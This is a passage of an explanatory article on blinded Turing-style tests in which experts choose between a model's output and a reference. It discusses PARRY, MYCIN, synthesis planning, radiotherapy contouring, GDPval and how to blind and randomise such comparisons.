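# Turing-Style Tests in Which Experts Choose Between a Model's Output and Ground Truth

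## What the test is and where it came from

A Turing-style test is a blinded test in which a judge must tell a machine's output from human or real output, or choose between them. In *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017) ran such a test with 45 postgraduate organic chemists and nine drug-like molecules. In each trial, a chemist saw a drawing of a molecule and two unlabelled plans for making it, and chose one. One plan came from the chemical literature and the other from a computer program, and both had the same number of reaction steps. The chemists picked the program's plan in 57.0 per cent of 128 choices, or 73 to 55.

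In this trial, the published plan is the ground truth, or reference, which the tester compares with the model's output. A reference can be a recorded fact or outcome, such as the organism that a laboratory grew from a patient's sample, or a human expert's work that the tester treats as the standard. In a forced choice, the judge (the person choosing) must pick one of the items shown. With two items, a judge who guesses is right half the time, so the chance level is 50 per cent. The win rate is the share of decisive responses (choices of one item over the other) that go to the model's output. All the chemists' responses were decisive, and the program's win rate was 57.0 per cent.

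Testers ask the judge one of three questions. The identification question is "Which of the two is the real one?" or "Which was made by the machine?" The preference question is "Which of the two is better?" The adequacy question is "Does this item fit the case?", which the judge answers for each item separately. Judges who are right half the time on an identification question cannot tell the items apart, but judges who split evenly on a preference question may be able to tell them apart easily and like them equally well.

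### Turing's game and the expert version

The name comes from Alan Turing, who wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that people could settle by trial. In the imitation game he described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most people now use "Turing test" to mean a simpler variant, as the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby noted in a draft chapter, *Validation* (1974). In this variant, the interrogator knows that one player is a person and the other is a machine, and must say which is the machine.

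*Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) distinguishes two layouts of the simpler variant, one with a single hidden party and one with two. Machines do worse with two, most likely because the interrogator can compare the answers directly. Warwick and Shah treat Turing's forecast of a 70 per cent identification rate as a pass mark.

The expert version keeps that direct comparison and changes most of the rest. The judge sees a fixed output (a treatment plan, a report, an outline on a scan) and cannot ask follow-up questions. The judge is a specialist in the subject, whereas Turing had in mind a jury that "should not be expert about machines". The two requirements don't strictly conflict, since a chemist may know nothing about software, but they tend to make the test measure different skills. There is a reference for the same case, so the judge compares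 two answers to one problem instead of two personalities.

A model's output is probably harder to detect when judges can't converse with the model, because asking questions is one of their better ways to identify a machine. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) had judges read finished text conversations, and the judges labelled the AI participants as AI only 47 per cent of the time. When other judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chatbot model, they told the two apart every time. The live game also placed the person and the model side by side and let the judges pick the topics, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the questioning itself. Newer models have since done far better in live three-party games.

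### Three early tests

Colby's group at Stanford was early to use expert judges. Its program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. It scanned each typed sentence for threats and insults, adjusted three variables labelled fear, anger and mistrust, and drew a reply from prepared lists. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes the first experiment, in which eight psychiatrists interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype. The patient came first in half the runs. Another 33 psychiatrists read the transcripts. Both groups rated how paranoid each interviewee was on a scale from 0 to 9, without knowing that one was a program. The team had found that judges who know this start asking questions designed to expose a program and neglect those a clinician would ask.

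The judges gave unequal final ratings in 35 pairs, and rated PARRY as the more paranoid in 15 of these (43 per cent). Colby's team took the closeness to one half as support for its simulation. That reading is hard to accept, because pooling PARRY's two versions hid clear differences from the patients in opposite directions. Judges rated the strong version, which had a system of delusions, as more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 13 untied pairs. They did so for the weak version, which was merely suspicious, in only 4 of 22. The team reported this split too, and fairly read it as a sign that the program's settings worked as intended, but it doesn't support the claim that PARRY and the patients were indistinguishable.

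In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) then asked judges directly which interviewee was the patient and which was the program. They posted pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, both with the same interviewer, to 100 psychiatrists. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 per cent) were right. To address the possible objection that psychiatrists know patients but not programs, Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48 per cent) were right. Both figures are close to chance, but the samples were small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the psychiatrists ran from 35.9 to 66.5 per cent, so the data are also consistent with psychiatrists being able to identify the patient 60 per cent of the time.

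A later experiment by Colby cast more doubt on the test. His draft chapter *Validation* describes a version of PARRY that gave its stock replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Sixty-nine psychiatrists compared its transcripts with those of patients, and 34 (49 per cent) correctly identified which was which. Colby concluded that a test which a random model can pass is weak. Part of the problem may be that judges mistook the program's failures for symptoms. In one interview with the ordinary PARRY, a psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld and got the reply "No one has any power over gangsters". The psychiatrist called this a non sequitur, then suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

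Colby learned more by having psychiatrists rate the transcripts on twelve dimensions. PARRY scored higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness and several others, and lower on delusions. Answers to the identification question had not revealed these differences or shown the builders what to repair.

MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended antibiotics. An early evaluation on blood infections had gone well but was hard to interpret, because it was unblinded and the specialists could not agree on the best therapy for each case. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) therefore used a blinded comparison on ten cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked the cases to be varied and difficult. Each case came with ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those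 of five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The researchers put all the prescriptions into one format and shuffled them.

Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then wrote their own recommendation for each case and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited reprint of the article by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports that the specialists accepted MYCIN's prescription in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 per cent. The results for the other prescribers were as follows:

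| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% (range 42.5% to 62.5%) |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% |
| Resident | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

The panel judged whether each prescription was adequate instead of choosing between two, so there is no win rate or 50 per cent chance level, and MYCIN's score has to be compared with those of the human prescribers. The student's score is a useful comparison because the panel rejected 70 per cent of the student's prescriptions. If it had accepted nearly everything, a high score for MYCIN would have been uninformative.

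Yu and colleagues could also check the prescriptions more objectively, against the organism that each patient turned out to have. MYCIN's choices would have worked against it in all ten cases, as would those of the faculty member with the lowest rating (42.5 per cent). The faculty member with the highest rating (62.5 per cent) missed a treatable organism once. With ten cases, this difference could easily be noise. Covering the organism is also only part of good prescribing, since a doctor can do that by giving three drugs where one would be enough. But expert approval and effectiveness were evidently separate measurements, and the study was better for having both.

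Chemists had long complained that synthesis-planning programs proposed steps that were obviously unreasonable to any chemist, so it was natural to measure their opinion. Segler's team again used a choice between two items, asking chemists to choose between synthesis plans by "personal preference and synthetic plausibility". The test was double-blind, so neither the chemists nor the people running it knew where a plan came from. The molecules were first reported after 2014, and the team had trained the program only on earlier reactions. The program's 57.0 per cent win rate did not differ significantly from an even split (p = 0.26).

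Judges who aren't paying attention also split evenly, so that figure alone would be open to the objection that discredited the PARRY result. Segler and colleagues partly answered it with a second comparison, between the same program and an older search method that often proposed unworkable steps. The chemists preferred the program in 68.2 per cent of 129 choices (p = 0.013), so they could evidently detect a large enough difference in quality. It is less clear whether they would have noticed a smaller one between the program and the literature.

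The wording of the claim also changed. The abstract of the 2017 preprint says that chemists "can no longer distinguish" the program's routes from published ones, although nobody had asked them to tell the routes apart. *Planning Chemical Syntheses with Deep Neural Networks and Symbolic AI*, the version published in *Nature* in 2018, says that chemists on average considered the two equivalent. This is closer to the question they answered, but still a stronger claim than finding no significant preference. For some molecules, the chemists did have clear favourites. In one case they preferred the published route, which used a familiar Grignard reaction, to a route from the program that the team considered reasonable but less conventional.

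### Why ask people instead of scoring a match

Automatically comparing a model's output with the reference and counting the matches takes less work than asking experts to choose between the two. Automatic matching works well when a task has one right answer. Many expert tasks have several, so a good answer that differs from the reference is counted as wrong.

For example, one of the synthesis program's neural networks proposes the next reaction, and its first proposal matched the published one only 31 per cent of the time. Its top fifty proposals included the published reaction in 72.5 per cent of cases. Chemists can nearly always make a molecule in more than one way, but a match score treats any reaction other than the recorded one as an error. Segler and colleagues found that the network's leading proposals were almost all reasonable, and were often the recorded reaction with a small change,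 such as an iodide in place of a bromide.

The same problem is worse in medicine. In one of the meningitis cases, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the eight evaluators had prescribed penicillin themselves, while the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. If answers were scored by whether they matched one doctor's prescription, half of this panel of leading specialists would fail, whichever doctor was chosen. Yu and colleagues gave this as the reason for their method, which they had designed for decisions with "no clear right or wrong choice".

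Radiotherapy teams face this problem whenever they outline tumours and organs on scans before treatment. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers evaluate software that draws these outlines. The usual score measures how far the software's outline overlaps with one doctor's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. But doctors' outlines differ from each other. In one study of cervical cancer, the software's outlines were closer to those of experienced oncologists than the outlines of mid-career and junior oncologists were. The overlap score may also be a poor guide to whether a clinician would use the outline, so researchers have sought clinicians' opinions in all three forms: some ask them to tell manual outlines from automatic ones, some ask for a blinded preference, and some ask for a rating of each outline.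 Baroudi and colleagues warn that such opinions are subjective and that judges often lack information the original doctor had, such as the findings of a physical examination.

There is broader evidence that human judgement and match scores measure different things. Across 25,650 tests in six language and vision tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's success at passing for human was only minimally correlated with its standard performance scores. This doesn't make human judgement the better measure. A match score doesn't depend on how convincing an answer looks, and where there is a hard fact to check, as with the organism in the meningitis cases, it would be odd to ask for opinions instead.

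Anyone running such a test first has to settle the question, the reference and the judges, because every later step depends on them. The tester next removes clues to each item's origin and randomises the order in which the items appear, then decides whether judges must pick one item or may also answer "both" or "neither". The number of judgements and the method of analysis should be fixed before judging begins. A wrong answer can look more convincing than the truth, so the plan also needs a check on accuracy that does not rely on the judges' impressions. After that, the tester can compare the result with chance and work out how strong a claim it supports.

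## Choosing the question, the reference and the judges

An identification question measures whether judges can tell where an item came from. A preference question measures which item the judge thinks is better. An adequacy question measures whether each item is good enough for the case, so both may pass or both may fail. The same judges can reach a different verdict on the same model for each question, so a good result on one does not establish a good result on the others.

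### Three questions put to one panel

*Feasibility of Continual Deep Learning-Based Segmentation for Personalized Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (Kim, Chun and colleagues, 2021) tested software that outlines healthy organs on scans of patients with head and neck cancer, so that the radiation can avoid them. The 26 judges came from three institutions: eight radiation oncologists, five medical physicists, five radiologists, four dosimetrists (who plan radiation doses) and four residents. They worked through 198 scenarios without knowing who or what had drawn each outline. Some scenarios asked them whether a person or a computer had drawn a single outline. Others asked them to choose between two outlines, or to say whether a single outline needed revision.

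One radiation oncologist had drawn all the manual outlines. The best model had learned from this doctor's work, including outlines on earlier scans of the same patients. The judges compared the two as follows:

| Judges' response | Doctor's outlines | Best model's outlines |
|---|---|---|
| "A human made this" | 61.9% | 54.0% |
| Preferred in a direct comparison | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Needs revision | 29.7% | 28.0% |

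The judges did little better than guessing when asked to identify the source of an outline. They would have been right about 54 per cent of the time with equal numbers of outlines from each source. They clearly preferred the doctor's outlines, but rated the doctor's and the model's equally on adequacy. These results are compatible. Small differences are easier to spot side by side, and the judges saw the outlines that way only when stating a preference. A difference of a few millimetres may also decide a preference without being worth correcting.

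Kim and colleagues concluded that the software had reached human-level performance. The adequacy result supports this for most organs, though not for the larynx, where 56.2 per cent of the model's outlines needed revision against 44.2 per cent of the doctor's. The preference result doesn't support it. They also report in their abstract that judges took the deep-learning outlines for human work 49.2 per cent of the time, averaged over two versions of the model. The relevant comparison for that figure is the 61.9 per cent for outlines a human had made, rather than 50 per cent.

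A preference question also can't show whether the preferred output is good. The study included an older method, deformable registration, which stretches the outlines from a patient's earlier scan to fit a new one. Judges preferred deep learning to this method 96.7 per cent of the time, but they also wanted to revise about three quarters of the older method's outlines, so it was easy to beat. A four-option design, which researchers have used for qualitative coding (labelling passages of text by theme), recovers some of this information by letting judges answer "both" or "neither".

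The question should follow from the claim the tester wants to make. Identification suits a model whose purpose is imitation, such as one that simulates patients for training doctors. It is a poor target for most other tools, because being better than the reference may make an output easy to detect. A hospital deciding whether to use outlining software needs the adequacy question most, and a preference question helps if the hospital must also choose between suppliers.

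### Facts and expert work as references

When the reference is an independently established fact, such as a measurement or a patient's outcome, a model can match it but cannot improve on it. Suppose a model predicts that a tumour will shrink, but later scans show that it grew. If judges choose the prediction over the actual outcome, this shows only that the prediction was more convincing, unless the record is wrong. The tester should check the record before drawing any conclusion.

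An expert's outline, label or report is different, because a model can improve on it. But the model may also win because the expert made a slip in that case, the judges trained in a different tradition, or the model's output was better presented. In the head and neck study, the judges wanted to revise 29.7 per cent of the doctor's outlines, nearly always for minor errors. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign of how much doctors vary. They did not analyse how consistent the judges were, however, so we can't tell whether the judges agreed on which outlines were faulty or had different habits. It helps to have several experts make the reference together, or to check disputed cases against a fact, as the MYCIN researchers could with the organism each patient turned out to have.

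Sometimes the type of reference depends on the question. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used essays that people had written after reading news stories about harm to people or nature. The writers had rated their own feelings on six emotions, including sympathy and tenderness, and the average gave an empathy score from 1 to 7. Two language models, Llama 3 and GPT-4, scored the essays on the same scale. One writer whose essay included "my heart just breaks" had a self-rated score of 1.0, while the models gave the essay 6.4 and 6.08. Another writer, who had written a flat summary of a mining disaster, had a self-rated score of 7.0, while the models gave 1.83 and 1.67.

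A self-rating is the best available record of what the writer felt, but it is only one opinion of how much empathy the essay expresses, and the writer may have been hurrying through a paid task. Hasan and colleagues treat both scores as errors. This seems right for the first essay but is less clear for the second, because a person can be deeply moved and still write a dull paragraph. The team later asked judges which of the two kinds of score better reflected the empathy expressed in the essay. This wording favours the models, which were given only the essay.

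### Which cases the judges see

For that test, Hasan and colleagues picked the 20 essays on which the models and the writers disagreed most. Three co-authors served as judges and saw each essay with its two scores in random order, without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the model's score for 18 of the 20 essays, unanimously for eight and by two to one for ten. Counting majorities overstates the judges' preference for the model, which received 46 of the 60 individual votes (77 per cent).

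The selection of essays limits the claim further. Across 1,000 essays, the two models' scores were 0.78 points apart on average, while Llama's differed from the writers' by 1.72 points and GPT-4's by 1.81. If the writers' scores are the noisier ones, as Hasan and colleagues believe, then choosing the essays with the largest gaps mostly selects the writers' worst mistakes. The team replaced a writer's score in the training data only if it was several points away from the model's, and the result supports this. The result doesn't show whether the model would win on a typical essay, and Hasan and colleagues limit their claim to cases of high disagreement.

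The choice of judges is a separate weakness. All three co-wrote the paper, which argues for model-generated labels, so they have an interest in the result. Blinding reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since someone who knows the project may guess which score is the suspicious one. The paper describes the judges as academics with PhDs, two in mid-career and one senior, and doesn't mention any training in psychology. The same result of 18 out of 20 would have been much more persuasive from outside judges who knew the empathy scale but not the hypothesis.

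Small samples of cases can mislead even without deliberate selection. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Organ Segmentation for Radiation Therapy*, calculated overlap scores for two commercial outlining tools on 1,200 patients, but their blinded survey of clinicians reported only two sample cases for each region of the body. Ten judges answered questions about source, need for correction and preference, and they usually preferred the manual outlines. For OncoStudio, one of the tools, 30 per cent of the judges thought the outlines of one male pelvis needed correcting, and 80 per cent thought so for the other. For the two female pelvises, the figures were 20 and 70 per cent. The tool and the judges were the same each time, so a result based on two cases depends heavily on which patients are in the survey.

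The source of the cases also matters. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers to clinical questions in blinded pairs. The answers came from three general-purpose models and from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors; none came from humans. On questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, the tool's wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. On questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the margin was smaller, at 14.1 points.

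The safest approach is to draw cases at random from the setting where people will use the model, following a rule the tester fixes before seeing any output. Rare or difficult cases may deserve extra weight, but the tester should then report them separately. Results on hand-picked disagreements can also be informative, as long as no one presents them as an overall win rate.

### One item at a time or two

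A tester can show judges a single item and ask about its source, or show a model's item beside the reference. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, tried both soon after ChatGPT appeared. They took questions with existing human answers from fields including medicine, finance and law, and collected ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Eight frequent ChatGPT users and nine people who had never heard of it then tried to spot the machine's work. The figures show how often they recognised ChatGPT's answers:

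| Judges and format | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users, two answers | 90% | 93% |
| Frequent users, one answer | 81% | 86% |
| Newcomers, one answer | 48% | 54% |

These rates describe a model from 2022, so they can't be used to judge how detectable current models are. The gap between paired and single-answer formats is more likely to last, because a direct comparison shows judges what a human answer to the same question looks like. The gap was widest on English encyclopaedia-style questions about computer science, where frequent users recognised 97 per cent of ChatGPT's answers when they were paired with human ones, but only 61 per cent when each answer was shown alone. The gap also fits Warwick and Shah's observation that machines do worse in conversation games when the interrogator has two hidden parties to compare.

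The single-answer figures have a weakness, though, because Guo and colleagues report only the share of ChatGPT answers that judges identified. A judge who labelled every answer as ChatGPT's would have scored 100 per cent. In a pair, one answer is always the human's, so suspecting both doesn't raise the score. A researcher who shows single items therefore has to include references too and report how often judges mistake them for machine output, as Kim and colleagues did.

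Guo and colleagues also asked the frequent users which answer in a pair was more helpful. They chose ChatGPT's 57 per cent of the time in English and 54 per cent in Chinese, but the results varied widely between fields. The users recognised ChatGPT about equally often on English medical questions (97 per cent) and general-knowledge questions (98 per cent), but they found it more helpful only 23 per cent of the time on the medical questions, compared with 72 per cent on the general-knowledge ones. These helpfulness judgements were hardly blind, however, since the users could nearly always tell which answer was ChatGPT's.

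Pairs are usually better for identification and preference questions, because they reveal smaller differences. Single items suit the adequacy question, because seeing a second answer might shift the judge's standard. Single items are also closer to ordinary use, since a doctor reading a report rarely has another version to compare it with.

### Who counts as an expert

The "experts" in the ChatGPT test were experts on ChatGPT, not doctors or lawyers, so their views on which medical answer was more helpful are lay opinions. They were the right people to ask to identify the model's answers, because familiarity with the model improved accuracy. In English, they were right 81 per cent of the time, while newcomers were right 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Anyone who wants to claim that experts can't detect a model's output should recruit at least some judges who know both the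 subject and the model, since judges new to the model may learn to detect its output after a few weeks of practice.

Knowledge of the subject matters more for judging preference and adequacy, but a broad professional label may not guarantee it. Half of the ten judges in Choi and colleagues' survey were radiation therapists, while radiation oncologists had drawn and approved the manual outlines. Therapists work with such outlines daily and may notice practical problems, but they may apply a different standard from the oncologists who draw them. Reporting results by profession would show whether the groups judged differently.

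Feng and colleagues were stricter and matched each question to physicians in the relevant specialty. They also recorded whether each judge had an OpenEvidence account (52.3 per cent did), and the tool's lead was smaller among those without one. Regular users may have become used to its style, or may have started using it because they already liked that kind of answer. Either way, it is worth asking judges whether they have used the model before, because researchers can't recover this information afterwards.

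Even well-matched specialists disagree. Two physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the quality they were rating. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities and was only 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the answer. The paper calls the higher figures "moderate to high", but common rules of thumb would call them "fair". A single judge's choice is therefore weak evidence of which answer was better in a particular case, even if the average over many cases is reliable.

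Judges also need the information that the maker of the reference had. Baroudi and colleagues' warning about missing examination findings applies beyond radiotherapy. An expert's decision can look wrong to judges who haven't seen the reason for it, while the output of a model that worked from the same limited file as they did looks sensible. This biases the test towards the model. The tester can give judges the full file, or remove cases in which the expert relied on something that can't be shared. If neither is possible, the question and the conclusion should cover only what the judges can see.

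### People against people

A win rate against one expert is hard to interpret without knowing how another expert would have done against the same one. In the head and neck study, the model won 36.1 per cent of comparisons with the doctor. If a second doctor's outlines had also won about 36 per cent against the first doctor's, the model would be as good as the second doctor, and the first doctor's outlines would be unusually good or unusually close to the judges' taste. If the second doctor had won half, the model would be clearly worse. The study had no second set of manual outlines, so either could be true.

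To get this baseline, the tester replaces the model's output with another person's work in some of the pairs and leaves the reference unchanged. Comparing randomly chosen experts with each other and labelling the items at random would not help, since the result would be 50 per cent whatever the experts' quality. Human pairs are also useful when judges must say which of two items is the machine's. The judges will name one even when people made both, and their reasons show what they mistake for signs of a machine.

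For labels and scores, there is a way to make the comparison without a separate panel of judges. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start with at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. They leave out one person at a time and check, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. This gives two proportions for each person *j*:

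- ρ<sub>f</sub>, the share of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as *j* does
- ρ<sub>h</sub>, the share on which *j* agrees with them at least as well as the model does

Ties count towards both ρ<sub>f</sub> and ρ<sub>h</sub>. The model wins against *j* if ρ<sub>f</sub> is significantly greater than ρ<sub>h</sub> − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. For example, if ρ<sub>h</sub> is 0.82 and ε is 0.1, ρ<sub>f</sub> has to exceed 0.72. A ρ<sub>f</sub> of 0.78 does, but a t-test must still show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people after a correction for running several tests.

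Calderon and colleagues applied this method to ten datasets and six language models, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed. As the example shows, a model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it would replace, so the tester has to justify ε. The method also favors agreement with the group. If most of the group shares a mistake, a model or person that avoids it will lose.

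### GDPval, a preference test across 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) put a preference question to professionals on a large scale. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, editors and engineers, in nine sectors of the US economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with supporting files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The 220 tasks that OpenAI has released take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

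Other professionals from the same occupation then saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked the products. Each comparison took over an hour on average, whereas the median in Feng and colleagues' study was about two minutes per submission. The team sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, which gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Blinding was imperfect, because graders could sometimes recognise a model's style.

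Two graders of the same pair agreed 71 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of comparisons. That is more than 2.4 percentage points short of parity with the professionals, because counting every tie in the model's favour puts parity above 50 per cent. If a tenth of comparisons are ties, a model that wins and loses equally often scores 55 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, shows the share of outright wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

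The results also show that a preference question can measure several qualities at once. Claude came first. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. When the team prompted GPT-5 to check its files for visual faults and other errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

Patwardhan and colleagues then added something close to an adequacy question. They gave new graders a set of GPT-5's losing products and asked how bad each one was. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 per cent that were "catastrophic". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", which means that many of the losing products were still usable. In 23 per cent of the ratings, the new grader thought the model's product was better. The team re-examined only the losses,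 and a second look at the wins would presumably have overturned some of those too, so the 23 per cent doesn't mean that the original score was too low.

Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties can't explain a score this high, because even if a third of the comparisons had been ties, GPT-5.5 would have won more than three quarters of the rest. The published results still lack the kind of human baseline described above, so they don't show how often a second professional would have beaten the first.

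More recent rankings mostly compare models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results on GDPval-AA, a variant that uses Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players by their results against one another. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 (1866 points) leads Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of the time. These ratings show which model is ahead, but they can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

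## Blinding the pairs and randomising their order

Some graders in GDPval could recognise a model's style, and a grader who knows that a machine made one of the items may respond to that fact as well as to the work. Blinding guards against this by hiding where each item came from. Randomising the order guards against position bias, the tendency to choose an item because of where or when it appears.

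### How a label changes a rating

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University measured the effect of labels in an experiment with 1,682 adults, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. Each participant read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. People had written three, and ChatGPT had written the other three on comparable themes. The researchers told each participant either that a person had written the story or that an AI had. Some of these labels were false, so the experiment could separate the effect of the text from the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote it.

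According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026), readers rated the AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement than the human ones. Ratings of the AI stories rose by a further 3 per cent when readers believed a person had written them. AI stories with a human label got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The label had a smaller effect than the text, but one large enough to distort a comparison. If the label affects human stories equally, truthful labels would have cut the AI's lead on quality from 6 per cent to about 3.

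PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 other experiments, with 27,491 participants, who also rated creative writing lower when told that AI had produced it. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin at Princeton University used a format closer to a Turing-style test. They asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the authorship labels. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) reports that both the people and the models showed a strong bias based on the supposed author.

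None of these readers were specialists judging work in their own field, so it's unclear how large the effect would be on a panel of doctors. It could also reverse, because naming a tool that a doctor already trusts might raise its score.

### Preparing the items

A tester can prepare and run a blinded comparison in seven steps:

1. Remove the source's name and anything that implies it, such as file names, dates, author fields, a doctor's initials or a chatbot's offer of further help.
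2. Give both items the same layout and a similar length, unless layout or length is part of what the test measures.
3. Give each item a random code. Leave the key, which links codes to sources, with someone who has no contact with the judges.
4. Assign positions so that each source comes first in half of the pairs.
5. Shuffle the trials separately for each judge, so that tiredness and practice don't always affect the same cases.
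6. Show a few finished pairs to a colleague who knows the model well, and ask which items the model made. Fix any giveaway (a clue to the source that has nothing to do with the question) before the real judges start.
7. When all the judging is over, ask the judges what they noticed.

The second step is usually the hardest, because editing an item can change what is being tested. The MYCIN researchers could put every prescription into one format fairly easily, since a prescription is a short list of drugs and doses. Prose carries many more clues to its source. In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) asked 67 students who had taken game theory to tell professors' problems from ones that GPT-5 had written. Before the students saw the problems, another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reduced each one to a terse summary and then wrote a new problem from the summary. The original solution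 still had to apply to the new problem. The professors' problems were rewritten as well as GPT-5's, since rewriting only GPT-5's would have introduced another clue.

The students saw one problem at a time and identified its source correctly in 50.9 per cent of cases, even though each correct answer earned them 50 cents. But the rewriting had not removed differences in length. The professors' problems averaged 149 words, while GPT-5's averaged 188 with a long prompt and 165 with a short one. Gemini wrote all the solutions, and those for the professors' problems were longer relative to the length of the problem. A simple statistical classifier that used nine features of this kind identified the source of problems it had not seen 67 to 70 per cent of the time.

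The students evidently made little use of the clue, though judges with more practice might. A tester can run the same kind of classifier before recruiting anyone. If word counts alone predict the source, the tester can choose pairs of similar length. But removing the difference isn't always right. Golub and colleagues think the professors' problems demand more reasoning for each line of set-up, which is a difference in substance that a teacher would care about.

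Rewriting also narrows the claim a test can support. Golub and colleagues' result applies to the rewritten problems, and a hospital that plans to use a model's reports unedited would learn less from a test of edited versions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests cutting answers to a fixed length as an option when the judge is a model. In an expert comparison, this is riskier than rewriting because the cut could remove the only sentence that is wrong.

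Keeping the key from staff matters because they can unintentionally reveal which output is the model's while handing out the pairs, answering questions or chasing late replies. Segler's double-blind chemistry test avoided this risk. An independent keyholder is especially useful when some of the researchers work for the company that makes the model.

Questioning the judges after the test can help show whether the blinding worked. Golub and colleagues asked the students to describe their strategy and predict their own accuracy. On average, the students expected to be right 54.3 per cent of the time, and their predictions had no clear relationship to how well they did. In a preference test, the tester can ask the judges to guess which items came from the model and why. A correct guess doesn't prove that the blinding failed, because a judge may assume that the worse item was the machine's. A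 reason such as "the font was different" points to a flaw in the blinding, while "it missed a lymph node" is a judgement about quality. The tester should save these questions for the end, because asking them earlier would show the judges what to look for.

### A worked protocol from cervical cancer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Deep-Learning-Based Model for Cervical Cancer CTV Segmentation*, describe a blinded comparison in enough detail for others to copy. Their program outlines the clinical target volume (CTV), the region that radiotherapy must cover, on scans of patients with cervical cancer. They trained it on 237 patients, partly by using a second network trained to distinguish its outlines from the oncologists'. They tested it on 20 other patients from one hospital. Oncologists redrew these patients' outlines to current guidelines, and a committee of eight senior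 oncologists corrected and approved them.

Ten of the patients went into the direct comparison, which had the following steps:

1. The researchers picked 20 slices at random from each patient's scan, or 200 in all.
2. They drew the program's outline and the committee's outline on the same slice, one in red and one in green, and chose the colours at random for each slice.
3. They shuffled the slices and gave each one a code.
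4. Nine radiation oncologists from six centres chose the outline that was more suitable for clinical use. They had 30 seconds per slice.
5. Two weeks later, the same oncologists judged the same slices in a new order with new colours.

The two outlines lie on top of each other, so colour distinguishes them here, as position does in most tests. Blue and yellow would have been safer than red and green, because several per cent of men have trouble telling red from green and because green may suggest "correct".

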